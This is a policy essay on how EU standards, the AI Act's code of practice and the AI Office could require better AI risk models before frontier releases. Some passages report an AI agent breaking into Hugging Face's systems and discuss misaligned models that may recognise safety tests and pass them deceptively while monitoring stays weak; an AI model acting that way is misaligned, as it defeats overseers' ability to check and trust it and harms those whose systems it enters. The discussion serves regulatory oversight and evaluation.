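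This was unnecessary in principle, because harmonised standards are voluntary and companies could have worked out their own methods from the Act. But many had been waiting for the standards, and legislators did not want to impose the costs of complying without them. The start of a compulsory duty therefore came to depend, in practice, on a voluntary document.

Anyone designing a similar system for AI risk models should expect the same pressure. Developers would have seats on the committee, and some of them would benefit if the duty started late. A few unpaid experts with other work to do could easily cause that delay without any sabotage. It would be safer for the law to set a date by which developers need an adequate risk model, whether or not a standard exists. The EU did this for developers of general-purpose models, whose duties have applied since August 2025, with a code of practice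 in place of a standard.

### Private authors and public law

The most important court case on harmonised standards was a dispute between James Elliott Construction and Irish Asphalt. James Elliott had built a youth centre in Dublin using crushed rock from Irish Asphalt. The rock contained pyrite, which swelled and cracked the floors and ceilings. The contract required the rock to meet a European standard, and the Irish Supreme Court asked the EU's Court of Justice whether the EU court could interpret that standard.

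In *James Elliott Construction v Irish Asphalt* (2016), the Court of Justice held that it could interpret a harmonised standard because the standard formed part of EU law. A private body had written the standard, but the Commission had requested it, monitored the work and published a reference to it in the Official Journal, and EU legislation gave it legal effects.

The ruling would be useful for AI. If the Commission and a developer disagreed about which sequences of events were "significant" enough to need a realistic estimate, EU judges could give an answer that applied in every member state. But the ruling also strengthened a constitutional objection. If a cited standard is part of the law, a private committee has written law, although the EU treaties give it no power to do so.

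The usual reply is that the Commission keeps control because it decides which standards to request and cite. This is convincing only if the Commission checks their content carefully. After the ruling, industry groups complained that its checks had become too legalistic and slowed citations. They may be right about the delay, but citing standards quickly with little scrutiny would make the objection harder to answer. To check a standard on catastrophic risk, the Commission would need staff who could build a risk model themselves.

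In the same judgment, the Court held that the presumption did not bind the Irish judges when they applied general sales law to decide whether the rock was of merchantable quality. By analogy, a developer that met an AI standard could cite that in its defence if customers or victims sued, but could not expect the AI Act's presumption to end the case.

Another dispute concerned access to standards. Public.Resource.Org, the nonprofit that also fought ASTM in the United States, and an Irish group, Right to Know, asked the Commission for copies of four standards. Three dealt with toy safety and the other with nickel released from objects that touch the skin. The Commission refused, to protect the standards bodies' commercial interests, including their copyright.

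In *Public.Resource.Org v Commission* (2024), the Court of Justice annulled the Commission's refusal to disclose the standards. The Court reasoned that harmonised standards are part of EU law and that people need to be able to read the law to know their rights and duties, so there was an overriding public interest in disclosure. Standards bodies had warned that free access would undermine the sales that fund their work. The Court left their copyright in place, so they can still sell standards, but the Commission can no longer rely on those sales to refuse a request for a cited text.

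The judgment concerned standards that already had legal effects, not drafts, and DIN sells copies of the draft on AI risk management from €173.40. The European Trade Union Confederation's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025) warns that all ongoing projects are subject to confidentiality requirements. Outsiders therefore see little of the argument before the enquiry, and by then the experts have settled most of the text.

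Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns against corporate lobbying, complained to the European Ombudsman about the transparency and inclusiveness of AI standard-setting. On 27 November 2026 the Ombudswoman, Teresa Anjinho, asked the Commission to improve transparency (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026). Some confidentiality helps experts change their minds without embarrassing their employers. But a record of which options the committee rejected, and why, would reveal much less about individuals than full disclosure and would help the Commission check the result.

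Critics also argue that private bodies should not settle questions of value. The AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to reduce the remaining risk until it is "acceptable", and engineers have no special authority to decide what other people should accept. Food safety experts can often avoid the problem by agreeing on a numerical limit, such as a maximum concentration of lead. Pouget and colleagues doubt that the AI committee could find similar limits, because the Act covers too many different uses and there is much less experience to draw on.

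According to DIN, the committee's draft risk management standard requires providers to establish objective criteria for acceptable risk but does not specify acceptable levels. This answers the charge that engineers are imposing their values on the public, but it leaves the decision to the company that profits from the product. A provider could set a lenient criterion, apply it consistently and still conform to the standard.

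A standard for AI risk models would raise fewer of these questions than a standard for acceptable risk, since it would deal mainly with how to estimate risk. But someone would still have to decide which harms to count, how unlikely an event must be before analysts can ignore it, and which decisions justify the expense of a better risk model. The Commission or the legislature should answer these questions before the committee starts work.

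### Making the presumption depend on the level

If CEN and CENELEC publish an AI risk-model standard with two levels, a rule has to stop developers from claiming the presumption of conformity for a major release when they have met only the lower level, which accepts best guesses. That rule could go in at least three places: the standard, the citation and the law.

The simplest solution is to put the choice of level in the standard. A binding clause would require the higher level for the first public release of a more capable model. A developer that used the lower level would not conform to the standard, so it would get no presumption of conformity for that release. The Commission could cite the standard in the ordinary way.

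Machinery law already works somewhat like this. EN ISO 13849-1, which the Commission has cited, covers the control systems that keep machines safe, such as a light curtain that stops a press when someone reaches into it. The standard has five performance levels. The chance of a dangerous failure per hour must be below 1 in 10,000 at the lowest level and below 1 in 10 million at the highest. The required level depends on how badly the machine could injure someone, how often people are exposed to the danger, and whether they could avoid it.

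Copying this for AI could lead to circular reasoning, because the manufacturer assesses those factors. A developer could use a rough risk model to conclude that the risk was low, and then cite the low risk to justify having only a rough risk model. The level should therefore depend on facts that an outsider can check, such as whether the AI model is being released publicly for the first time or has passed a specified test of hacking ability.

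If the committee left the choice of level out, the Commission could add it when citing the standard. The restriction might read:

> Conformity with the lower level does not confer a presumption of conformity with Article 55 for the first public release of a more capable model.

The password restriction in EN 18031 is a useful precedent, since it also withheld the presumption from products that used an option the standard allowed. A restriction could even apply to individual requirements, so that a developer relaxing a safeguard would need the higher level only for the parts of its risk model that the change affects.

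A restriction imposed by the Commission would have a less secure legal basis than a clause in the standard. Under Regulation 1025/2012, the Commission must cite a standard that satisfies the legal requirements it aims to cover. To restrict the lower level, the Commission would have to show that best guesses are an inadequate way to assess systemic risk before a major release. They do seem inadequate, but Article 55 does not mention levels, and a developer could ask the EU courts to annul the restriction.

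Legislation could remove this doubt by setting the levels directly, as construction law does for permanent anchor devices and safety hooks. Engineers decide how to measure performance in the standard for these products, EN 17235:2024, while public officials set the threshold levels and classes of performance in a separate Commission regulation. The European Commission checked the standard against that regulation before citing it.

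This division of work would also be best for AI risk models, because choosing a level for each kind of release is partly a decision about how much risk to tolerate. But the AI Act does not clearly give the Commission a similar power over the quality of risk assessments, so legislators would probably have to amend the Act.

Even a well-designed link between levels and decisions would have less force than a permit, because a developer that did not meet the higher level would lose only the presumption of conformity and could still release its model.

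The Commission has not yet written a standardisation request for general-purpose models, so it could ask for separate levels from the start. It could also list the decisions that need the higher level and tell CEN and CENELEC that it will not cite a standard that leaves the choice of level to developers.

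## Using a code of practice until a standard exists

The AI Act's duties for developers of general-purpose models already apply, so developers cannot wait for CEN and CENELEC to finish a standard. Until then, they can follow the voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025. Its safety and security chapter commits signatories to modelling catastrophic risks, estimating them and reporting the results to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that enforces those duties. This is the closest any arrangement now in force comes to having a regulator review frontier developers' risk models.

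### Evidence, not a presumption

Article 55(2), as reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, gives developers of the most capable models three ways to show that they comply. They may rely on the code until a harmonised standard is available. Once it is, meeting the standard gives them a presumption of conformity. Developers who do neither must demonstrate "alternative adequate means of compliance", which the Commission assesses.

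Following the code does not create a presumption of conformity, although some accounts claim that it does. The encyclopedia entry *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, for example, states that EU regulators will assume that developers who follow the code comply with the law. The recitals of the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the July amendment that postponed the high-risk rules, state that codes of practice have limited legal effect and "do not grant a presumption of conformity". Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025), who led the drafting, also warn in *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* that following the code is not conclusive evidence of compliance.

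Following the code therefore counts in a developer's favour, but the AI Office can still ask for better evidence and reach its own view. In this respect the code works more like the NRC's endorsement of the PRA standard than like a harmonised standard. Signatories can also expect an easier time. The Commission's guidelines promise them increased trust, while developers that have not signed should expect more requests for information, according to Christoph (2026), in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*

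Article 55 lets developers rely on a code of practice "until a harmonised standard is published". It does not make clear whether, if the first standard covered only risk assessment, a developer could still rely on the code for its safeguards. The Commission should settle this before it requests a standard.

### Adequate, but no longer capable of general validity

Article 56 tells the AI Office to encourage codes of practice that cover developers' duties. The Commission appointed independent experts to lead the drafting of the safety chapter, and they finished in nine months, much faster than the five years JTC 21 needed to get one standard cited. Nearly 1,000 stakeholders contributed to the code as a whole, according to Partnership on AI's *Shaping the EU AI Act's Code of Practice*. But the code is not a consensus standard, because the appointed experts decided how to handle the comments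 and no balanced committee voted on the result.

Just before the duties took effect on 2 August 2025, the Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, approved the code as meeting the Act's requirements. They assessed the code itself, so their approval does not establish that any particular developer's risk model is good enough.

The original Act let the Commission give a code "general validity" across the EU by an implementing act, a binding measure adopted under powers in the main law. The July 2026 amendment removed this power. Legislators reasoned that formal approval was not strictly necessary for documents with so little legal effect. The Commission can now assess whether the code is adequate, publish its assessment and monitor how well the code works. Readers can easily miss the change because online copies such as the Future of Life Institute's *Article 56* print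 the old sentence after the new text.

The Commission also has a stronger power. Under Article 56(9), if the AI Office finds a code inadequate, the Commission may adopt common rules for carrying out the duties in Article 55. Those rules could set levels for risk models, and the Commission would not first have to request a standard and see the request fail, as it must for common specifications. The August 2025 deadline for finishing the code is better read as applying only to an unfinished code, since the Act expects the Commission to keep evaluating codes after that date, though a developer might argue that the power lapsed then. The larger obstacle is that the Commission would have to declare its own code inadequate.

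### What signatories have to supply

A signatory to the code writes a framework for managing systemic risk, carries out a full assessment before releasing a model, and sends the AI Office a Model Report. The full text is in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*. Some requirements are specific enough for a reviewer to check, while others leave nearly everything to the developer.

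| Element | What the developer supplies | What a reviewer can check | What the code leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk tiers | Levels of danger, defined by what the AI model can do | Whether the tiers are measurable and include one the model has not reached | Where to draw the lines |
| Risk modelling | The pathways by which each harm could come about | Whether the developer has modelled each identified risk | The method, and how many scenarios to cover |
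| Risk estimates | Probability and severity | Whether both are there | Whether to use numbers or words |
| Acceptance criteria | Rules for deciding whether the risk is acceptable, with a safety margin | Whether the developer applied its own rules | How much risk is acceptable, and how wide the margin is |
| Model Report | The case for release and the evidence behind it | Delivery date, lack of redactions, at least five random samples from each relevant evaluation | How detailed the risk model must be |
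| External evaluation | Tests of the AI model by independent evaluators | Whether the evaluators are qualified, or the developer searched for some | Which tests to run |

The code requires tiers for four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons or accidents; loss of control; large-scale cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. A tier describes how dangerous an AI model is, whereas a capability category in the nuclear standard describes how good a risk model is. When an AI model reaches a higher tier, the developer must add safeguards, but the code does not explicitly require better analysis.

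Developers must also forecast when they will have a model that exceeds the highest tier they have reached. They can give a range of dates or a probability distribution, and can draw on forecasts produced jointly with other developers. These forecasts could be very useful to a regulator with graded requirements, because they would show roughly when it will need reviewers for a better class of risk model. However, if developers rely on a joint forecast, one mistaken assumption about the pace of progress could leave them all unprepared at once.

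### How wide a margin?

The code's safety margin is one requirement that is sensible but hard to enforce. The margin must be "appropriate" and account for uncertainty, including the possibility that testers failed to bring out everything the model can do. Suppose a developer sets a tier at a 20% success rate in simulated break-ins to a grid's control systems, and its new model succeeds in 15 of 100 attempts. The model stays below the tier if the margin is two percentage points but not if it is ten.

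A more exact rule could require the whole 95% confidence interval for the model's true success rate to lie below the tier. With 15 successes in 100 attempts, the interval runs from about 9% to 23%, and the model would fail. With 60 successes in 400 attempts, the rate would still be 15%, but the interval would narrow to about 12% to 19% and the model would pass. The rule would therefore give developers a reason to test more. It would not correct for testers less skilled than real attackers, so reviewers would still need to judge the test itself.

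### "Moderate" is an acceptable answer

The code's requirements on risk modelling look demanding at first. Developers must use methods that are at least "state of the art", which the glossary defines as going beyond best practice. The glossary also describes risk modelling as a structured process for specifying the pathways to a harm, and the chain of steps in the blackout example fits that description well.

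But the code does not name any method that meets this test. It also allows estimates in words, such as a risk score of "moderate" or "critical". One developer could report a mean of 0.001 outages a year with its uncertainty, another could report "moderate", and both formats would be permitted. To object to the second, the AI Office would have to argue that the analysis behind the word was not state of the art, and the developer could reply that experts disagree about what is. A requirement such as QU-A3 would make that argument much shorter.

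Describing a risk in words is sometimes more honest than giving a number. For loss of control, any precise probability might be little more than a guess, and could look more reliable than it is. But the code permits descriptions in words for every risk and every decision, however good the available evidence.

The code is stronger on what follows from the estimate. A signatory may proceed with a model only if it has determined that the risks are acceptable, which is more than the FRONTIER Act would expressly require. But the developer chooses its own criteria. Defining them in advance only partly prevents it from adjusting its tolerance shortly before a release, although CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, argues that it does prevent this. A developer can update its framework if it explains why, and the deadline for confirming the framework is two weeks before the model goes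 on the market. It could raise a tier from 20% to 25% in that time. The AI Office would see the change and the stated reason within five business days, but the code does not give it a veto.

### Who looks at the risk model, and when

The Model Report is the most useful part of the code for reviewing a risk model. It must contain a detailed justification for the release, the results of the risk modelling, the estimates, and the assumptions about how people will use the model. The developer must also describe the conditions under which its justification would no longer hold. The AI Office receives the report unredacted, unless national security law requires redactions. The public may get only a summary, and only where publication is necessary to assess or reduce the risk.

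The report can arrive too late to affect the decision to release the model. It is due by the time the developer puts the model on the market, and the AI Office can allow up to 15 more business days if the developer is acting in good faith and sends an interim version. The interim version has to justify the release but doesn't have to include the risk modelling. Unlike a nuclear operator, which has to wait for the regulator's answer, an AI developer can release its model on the day it sends the report.

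External evaluators do not fill the gap either, because they test the AI model, not the risk model. They might confirm that safeguards fail in 10% of attacks without checking whether the developer multiplied that 10% by sensible figures for the other steps. Developers must provide assurance about their risk assessment to their own boards, but they need outside assurance only "as appropriate". No independent person has to check the risk model against a set of requirements, as peer reviewers do in the nuclear industry.

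A developer may go without external evaluators if it searches early and finds nobody qualified. A public call that stays open for 20 business days counts as an adequate search. The developer must then allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable. The exception is reasonable while good evaluators are scarce, but a developer could make its search fail by offering poor terms.

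### The AI Office's powers

The duties on general-purpose models applied for a year before the Commission could enforce them. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to investigate and fine developers, though models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini. The AI Office has four main powers.

- It can request documents and information, including the calculations behind an estimate.
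- It can evaluate an AI model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, with access to the source code if necessary.
- It can ask a developer to comply with its obligations, add safeguards, or restrict, withdraw or recall a model.
- The Commission can impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For Alphabet, Google's parent company, 3% would be more than €9 billion, as Christoph calculates.

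Of the AI Office's powers, evaluating AI models could improve risk models the most. If the AI Office repeated a developer's tests and got past the safeguards 30% of the time instead of the developer's 10%, the estimated frequency of blackouts would triple to 0.003 a year. The developer would then have to explain the difference or change its estimate.

Fining a developer for a poor risk model would be harder. The code is voluntary, so departing from it is not in itself an offence. The Commission would have to show that the developer had breached Article 55, which requires developers to assess systemic risk but does not specify how well. A fine for withholding the risk model or giving false information about it would be easier to defend.

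The Act also gives the Commission an option short of a fine. During a formal dialogue, a developer can offer commitments to deal with a systemic risk, and the Commission can make them legally binding. A developer under investigation might promise that before every major release it will report mean estimates and have outsiders review its risk model. Making that promise binding would in effect hold one company to the higher level of a standard without new legislation.

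So far the AI Office has preferred informal methods. Before August 2026 it collected information from developers and held "technical compliance dialogues" about how they assess and reduce risk. The European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* describes these dialogues as the Commission's first tool of choice and says it expects to intensify them, keeping the formal powers for cases where talking is not enough. Nuclear regulators also settle many technical points by discussion. But because the AI Office's dialogues are private, outsiders cannot tell whether it has ever persuaded a developer to correct a risk model, and other developers cannot learn from any corrections.

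An incident in July 2026 gave the AI Office an obvious first subject. *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) reports that an AI agent running on two OpenAI models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, an American platform for sharing AI models. A European association of small technology companies complained of Europe's "silence" about the break-in. Under the code, a serious incident is a ground for updating the Model Report if it materially undermines the case for release. Any developer whose risk model treated such an intrusion as very unlikely would have trouble defending that estimate.

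Staff numbers will limit how many risk models the AI Office can review closely. The office had 145 staff in July 2026, of whom 38 worked on AI safety and 34 on regulation and compliance. The chairs and vice-chairs of the safety chapter wanted 100 people in the safety unit alone. The Commission has proposed 38 more posts for the office, subject to the 2027 budget. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, a nonprofit that works on AI risk management, told Soares that the office should concentrate on the few companies with the most capable models. That makes sense for risk models too, since the office would learn more from reviewing three carefully than from reading fifteen quickly.

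Most of those companies have signed the code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. X signed only the safety and security chapter, which is the relevant one here. Meta has not signed the code but must still comply with Article 55, so it has to persuade the Commission that its own approach is adequate.

### No standard before 2030?

The code may have to last much longer than its drafters expected. *EU's wait-and-see approach leaves standards for AI models up in the air* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reported that in November 2025 the Commission was delaying work on standards for general-purpose models so that it could test the code first, and that developers could be without a standard until at least 2030.

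There is a good case for waiting. JTC 21 struggled to write standards for a law that was still changing, and a committee on AI risk models would have little experience to draw on today. Several years of Model Reports could show which methods give stable answers and which give answers that depend on who does the analysis. Waiting also leaves the AI Office free to ask for more than the code requires without having to rebut a presumption of conformity.

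That benefit depends on the Commission collecting the lessons and passing them on. Model Reports are confidential, so the experts who eventually write the standard may not be able to read them. The AI Office could publish an anonymised annual summary of the weaknesses it found, such as missing pathways or judgements that analysts wrongly treated as independent. Otherwise the committee might start in 2028 knowing little more than it would now.

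The code also needs to be kept up to date until a standard exists. The chairs and vice-chairs recommended regular reviews, perhaps every two years, and emergency updates in rare cases. On a two-year schedule, the first review would fall in mid-2027, which would be a good time to introduce levels.

### What graded requirements would take

The code already treats some decisions as more serious than others. Its recitals call for scrutiny in proportion to the risk, and several of its measures put this into practice. However, it does not link the seriousness of the decision to the quality of the risk model.

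| Decision | What the code requires now | What a graded version could add |
|---|---|---|
| Internal use during development | Lighter evaluations at points the developer chooses | A lower-level risk model, and a higher-level one before wide use |
| Release of a model no more capable than one already assessed | A comparison with the earlier model, and no external evaluation | A lower-level risk model, if reviewers accept the comparison |
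| First release of a more capable model | A full assessment | A higher-level risk model, with peer review |
| A change that undermines the case for a released model | A new full assessment before the change reaches the market | Higher-level estimates for the steps the change affects |

The levels would need numbered requirements in place of "state of the art". For a cyberattack, the lower level might require only a score in words, with reasons. The higher level might require a numerical range for each step, a mean for the final result, and an account of any judgement that affects more than one step. Where nobody can defend a number, as may be true for loss of control, the higher level could instead require the developer to explain what evidence is missing and widen its safety margin.

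The timing would also have to change so that, for decisions at the higher level, the AI Office receives the risk model and the peer reviewers' findings some weeks before the release. The AI Office would then have time to raise an objection while the developer could still easily act on it. The developer could go ahead without an answer, so the code would not become a licensing system.

The code's exceptions for smaller companies would also need attention. The code lets small and medium-sized developers give less detail in their Model Reports because their capacity is limited. That is a fair reason to ask them for less paperwork, but not to accept weaker analysis.

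Revising the code is the most obvious way to make these changes, and Article 56 directs the AI Office to encourage revisions, particularly as new standards emerge. Guidance might be quicker. According to the code's recitals, signatories should interpret it in line with any guidance from the AI Office, and may be able to rely on international standards that cover the same subjects. If a consensus standard for AI risk models appeared, the AI Office could state that it regards the higher level as state of the art for the first release of a more capable model, and list the clauses it does not accept. This would closely resemble what the NRC does in Regulatory Guide 1.200, and the Commission would not have to request a European standard first.

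Such guidance would not bind the courts, and a developer could argue that the AI Office had demanded more than Article 55 requires. Signatories could also leave the code if its requirements became stricter. The AI Office can discourage this by measuring every developer's "alternative adequate means" against the same levels, so a company that left would still have to show that its risk model was as good.

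## Judging whether AI risk models are ready for legal requirements

A regulator that demands a better risk model before a major release assumes that developers know how to build one. Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) give reasons to doubt this in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*. Drawing on a workshop with 22 experts in AI safety, cybersecurity, risk modelling and governance, they report no consensus on what the state of the art is, even though the EU's code of practice tells developers to use it.

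### From benchmark scores to damage

In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025), Barrett, Murray and colleagues nevertheless build quantitative models of several kinds of AI-assisted cyberattack. They break each attack into steps using MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of the techniques that real attackers use. Jackson and colleagues describe four ways AI can increase the damage in these models: more attackers, more attacks by each of them, better odds at each step, and greater harm when an attack succeeds. These effects multiply, so if an AI model raised each of the four by half, the expected damage would be about five times as high (1.5⁴).

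Historical data supply the baseline risk without AI. Experts then estimate how AI changes each part of the attack, based on a model's scores on two hacking benchmarks, Cybench and BountyBench. An expert might estimate that a model that solves half the tasks raises a novice's chance of breaking in from 1% to 5%. The analysts fit probability curves to the experts' answers, draw values from the curves many times, and combine each set of draws. The results form a range of possible damage instead of a single figure.

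The hardest step to defend in an AI risk model is using benchmark scores to estimate the risk of real attacks. A benchmark can show that an AI model has a skill, but not how often criminals using the model would succeed. Few people know enough about both hacking and AI to judge this, and different groups of experts disagree.

Barrett and colleagues also asked AI models to answer as experts would. This is much cheaper than consulting human experts, and some studies have found that the answers closely track those of human experts. Others have found that the answers vary between AI models and lean towards familiar subjects. A developer could also end up using its own AI model to assess the danger that model poses.

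Expert disagreement matters much more when a risk model multiplies the estimates. Suppose a model multiplies four uncertain inputs to get a central result of 0.001 outages a year, and expert opinion on each input ranges from half the central value to double it. If the errors are independent, some cancel, and the combined error grows with the square root of the number of inputs on a logarithmic scale. The result is then uncertain by a factor of 2^√4 = 4 in each direction, from 0.00025 to 0.004. But if one misjudgement about the AI model's abilities distorts all four inputs in the same direction, the factor is 2⁴ = 16, and the range is about 0.00006 to 0.016.

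Jackson and colleagues note that most current risk models assume their inputs are independent, although an AI model that writes malware well is probably also good at hiding it. Even careful analysts can't easily fix this, because a model with *n* inputs has *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs that might be related (10 pairs for five inputs, 45 for ten), and hardly anyone has measured those relationships. Bayesian networks, which represent how one uncertain factor depends on others, make the relationships explicit but still need numbers for them. A factor that depends on ten yes-or-no questions needs a probability for each of 1,024 combinations of answers.

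Many workshop participants doubted that more complicated models were worth having, since extra detail can give "a false sense of accuracy". A committee writing graded requirements for AI should therefore require better evidence and a fuller account of uncertainty at higher levels, but not necessarily more steps. In the nuclear standard, by contrast, higher categories generally require more detail.

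The PRA for AI framework focuses on a different weakness, that analysts may overlook a route to harm altogether. Wisakanto and colleagues have assessors work forward from what an AI system can do and backward from the harms it might cause. An assessor who starts from the system's skill at finding software flaws would soon reach the break-in at the grid's control systems. Working backward from the blackout, the same assessor might also think of a convincing fake message that tricks an engineer into shutting down a substation.

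The framework collects the results in a report card. Its broad bands of likelihood and severity suit weak evidence but are too coarse to decide close cases. For example, multiplying three probabilities that each lie between 1% and 10% gives a result anywhere from one in a million to one in a thousand. Even a systematic search can also miss some routes to harm, which would make the total too low. The workshop paper therefore suggests treating many current estimates as lower bounds.

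This is a small field, and people behind the PRA for AI framework, the cyberattack models and a Bayesian network proposal helped write the workshop paper. Their involvement makes the paper's praise for these methods slightly less credible and its long list of the methods' faults more credible.

### Agreeing with the answer but not the argument

Developers' own risk reports are often less numerical than these research models. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, uses eight main claims to argue that the risk from misalignment (an AI model pursuing goals its developer did not intend) is low. Most of these claims are graded in words. One is that it is "very unlikely" that a model has severe misalignment that affects its behaviour generally and that Anthropic has not noticed. Four narrower claims support this one, each using a particular kind of evidence to rate such misalignment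 only "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely".

Several weak pieces of evidence can add up to a strong case, but only if they don't share a flaw. Suppose a reviewer starts with a 20% chance that a model is misaligned, or odds of 1 to 4. The model passes two sets of tests, and an aligned model is five times as likely as a misaligned one to pass each. If the tests are independent, the odds fall to 1 to 100, a probability of about 1%. But a misaligned model that recognises one set as a test may recognise the other too, and then the second pass adds almost nothing and the probability stays near 5%. One limitation Anthropic lists for its own argument is that its models may notice tests more often than it believes.

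The report also contains a review of the assessment by Claude, Anthropic's own AI model. That may catch mistakes, but it isn't independent review.

In October, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, gave an outside opinion on part of Anthropic's risk report. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) relied solely on Anthropic's internal version of the report and called their review "relatively lightweight". Anthropic had the right to veto publication or redact the text but did neither, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions in response to its comments.

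Their best guess was that Anthropic was right and the risk as of July was low. But they believed this mainly because the models had limited capabilities, rather than because of the company's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples withheld from the public version also led them to think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

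An argument that depends on a model's limited capabilities may fail as soon as the developer trains a better model, and the developer would then have to make its case again. People who read only the public report would have been more reassured about the monitoring than Jurkovic and colleagues were, which gives regulators a good reason to insist on the unredacted version.

An earlier review, by METR in May, was similarly split (METR, 2026). It examined Anthropic's argument that Claude Opus 4.6 and the company's weaker models posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research and development. The argument relied partly on a survey about how people used the model. METR objected to the survey's small sample and the framing of its questions, and found that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no". METR would probably have rejected the conclusion on the evidence in Anthropic's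 report alone, but accepted it because of evidence that emerged after the model's release, including METR's own tests.

METR had much better access for its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November. It again agreed that catastrophic risk was low, but thought it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Outsiders will struggle to check that judgement because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative from an accompanying study, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), to avoid helping competitors. METR had at least secured the right to disclose that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on them.

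Without an agreed standard, outside experts can therefore find real faults in a risk argument but can't establish that the developer has failed. In its May review, METR judged the report under headings such as "analytical rigor" and "adequacy of information", and another reviewer might have chosen different headings or been less strict. Anthropic could reply that a company can show that a risk is low without confidently ruling out misalignment. With a standard, the two sides could argue about a numbered requirement instead of what "adequate" means.

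### How a bank's model earns approval

Bank regulators face a similar problem, because they let banks use their own models to calculate how much capital to hold against trading losses. In 1996 the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, an international group of regulators, set out conditions for doing so. A bank needs its regulator's approval to use its own model. Among other things, it must have a risk unit independent of its traders, use the model in its daily decisions, and test how the bank would cope with extreme markets. A bank without an approved model has to use a standard formula instead.

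Regulators then compare the model's estimates with actual results, which is called backtesting. The bank estimates a daily loss that it should exceed on only 1% of trading days. If the estimate is $10 million, any day with a larger loss counts as a miss. Over 250 trading days, or about a year, an accurate model should average 2.5 misses. Under the 1996 rules, the bank multiplied a ten-day version of its risk estimate by a multiplier that rose with the number of misses.

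| Misses in 250 days | Multiplier |
|---|---|
| 0 to 4 | 3.00 |
| 5 | 3.40 |
| 6 | 3.50 |
| 7 | 3.65 |
| 8 | 3.75 |
| 9 | 3.85 |
| 10 or more | 4.00 |

For a bank with a ten-day estimate of $30 million, six misses would raise the capital requirement from $90 million to $105 million. Ten misses would raise it to $120 million and lead regulators to presume that the model was wrong. Later Basel rules changed the risk measure and lowered the multipliers, but still require counting misses over a year.

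Even with 250 observations, the test often misclassifies models. An accurate model has about an 11% chance of five or more misses in a year, which is enough to incur a penalty. A model that misses on 2% of days, twice as often as it should, still has a 44% chance of avoiding it with four or fewer misses.

Backtesting is also a weak test of how a model will perform on the worst days, so a model can pass for years and then fail in a crisis. During the financial crisis of 2007–08, losses exceeded many banks' daily estimates far more often than 1% of the time, because the banks had fitted their models to calmer markets.

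### Three thousand years without a blackout

There is no comparable test for the risk model in the blackout example, which estimates 0.001 outages a year. If outages happen independently at a steady rate *r*, the chance of seeing none in *T* years is e^(−*rT*). To be 95% confident that the true rate is no higher than 0.001, a regulator would need enough quiet years that

e^(−0.001 × *T*) = 0.05,

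which gives *T* ≈ 3,000. The AI model in question might be obsolete in two.

Ten years without an outage would be weak evidence that the developer's estimate is accurate. If the developer estimated a rate of 0.001 per year and the true rate were 0.01, there would still be about a 90% chance of no outages in that time. A single outage would be much more informative, but the risk model is meant to help prevent one.

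Regulators can still check parts of the model. The first entry in the example is an estimate that two groups a year make a serious attempt. If the developer's monitoring caught nine in one year, the developer would have to raise the estimate, because the chance of seeing that many would be only about 1 in 4,000 if the estimate were right. A year with no detected attempts wouldn't justify lowering it, though, because the monitoring might just have been poor.

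Experiments can test other steps. The example assumes that groups with AI help break in 5% of the time, against 1% without it. A developer could recruit 400 novices, give half of them access to the AI model, and ask them all to attack a replica of the control systems. It should first record its prediction of about 10 successes with help and two without. If 30 of the novices with help succeeded, the 5% would look much too low. Jackson and colleagues consider such experiments an underexplored way to validate part of a risk model. The result would need some interpretation, because the experiment would use novices and a replica rather than criminals and the real grid.

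Past attacks are a less reliable guide than they seem. Reports of the same kind of incident can differ widely on the damage, and databases of software vulnerabilities usually do not record whether AI helped to exploit them. Attackers who work without AI will also become harder to find, so the 1% baseline in the example may soon be observable only in an experiment.

Analysts can also test a model's internal consistency by varying each input to see how much the result changes, and by checking whether the same inputs remain the most important when different experts supply the estimates. Reviewers can use the results to see where better evidence would help most, but a model that passes these tests can still be wrong.

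A better test is to have several teams model the same scenario separately. Differences in their results point to the assumptions that matter, while agreement is reassuring only to the extent that the teams used different experts and data. Teams that disagree about the total damage may still agree on which safeguard would reduce it most, and a regulator could reasonably rely on that ranking long before it could rely on the totals.

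### Legal force now or later?

Regulators have good reason to be cautious about turning today's methods into law. A rule requiring developers to derive probabilities from Cybench scores could soon become outdated, and developers that had built their procedures around it would have a reason to resist changing it. An official figure can also mislead. A minister who hears that a developer has a certified risk of 0.001 a year may not realise that 0.016 was also plausible.

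Ajeya Cotra (2026) makes a related objection in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*. She worries that talk of verifying and auditing AI companies is premature. Companies do not make standardised safety claims that an outsider could cleanly confirm or refute, and there are no settled methods for measuring whether an AI system would try to escape human control. Good results on alignment benchmarks might mean only that training taught the model to do well on them. Her argument is about loss of control, where the evidence is weakest. It applies less to cyberattacks, where at least some of the steps can be tested experimentally.

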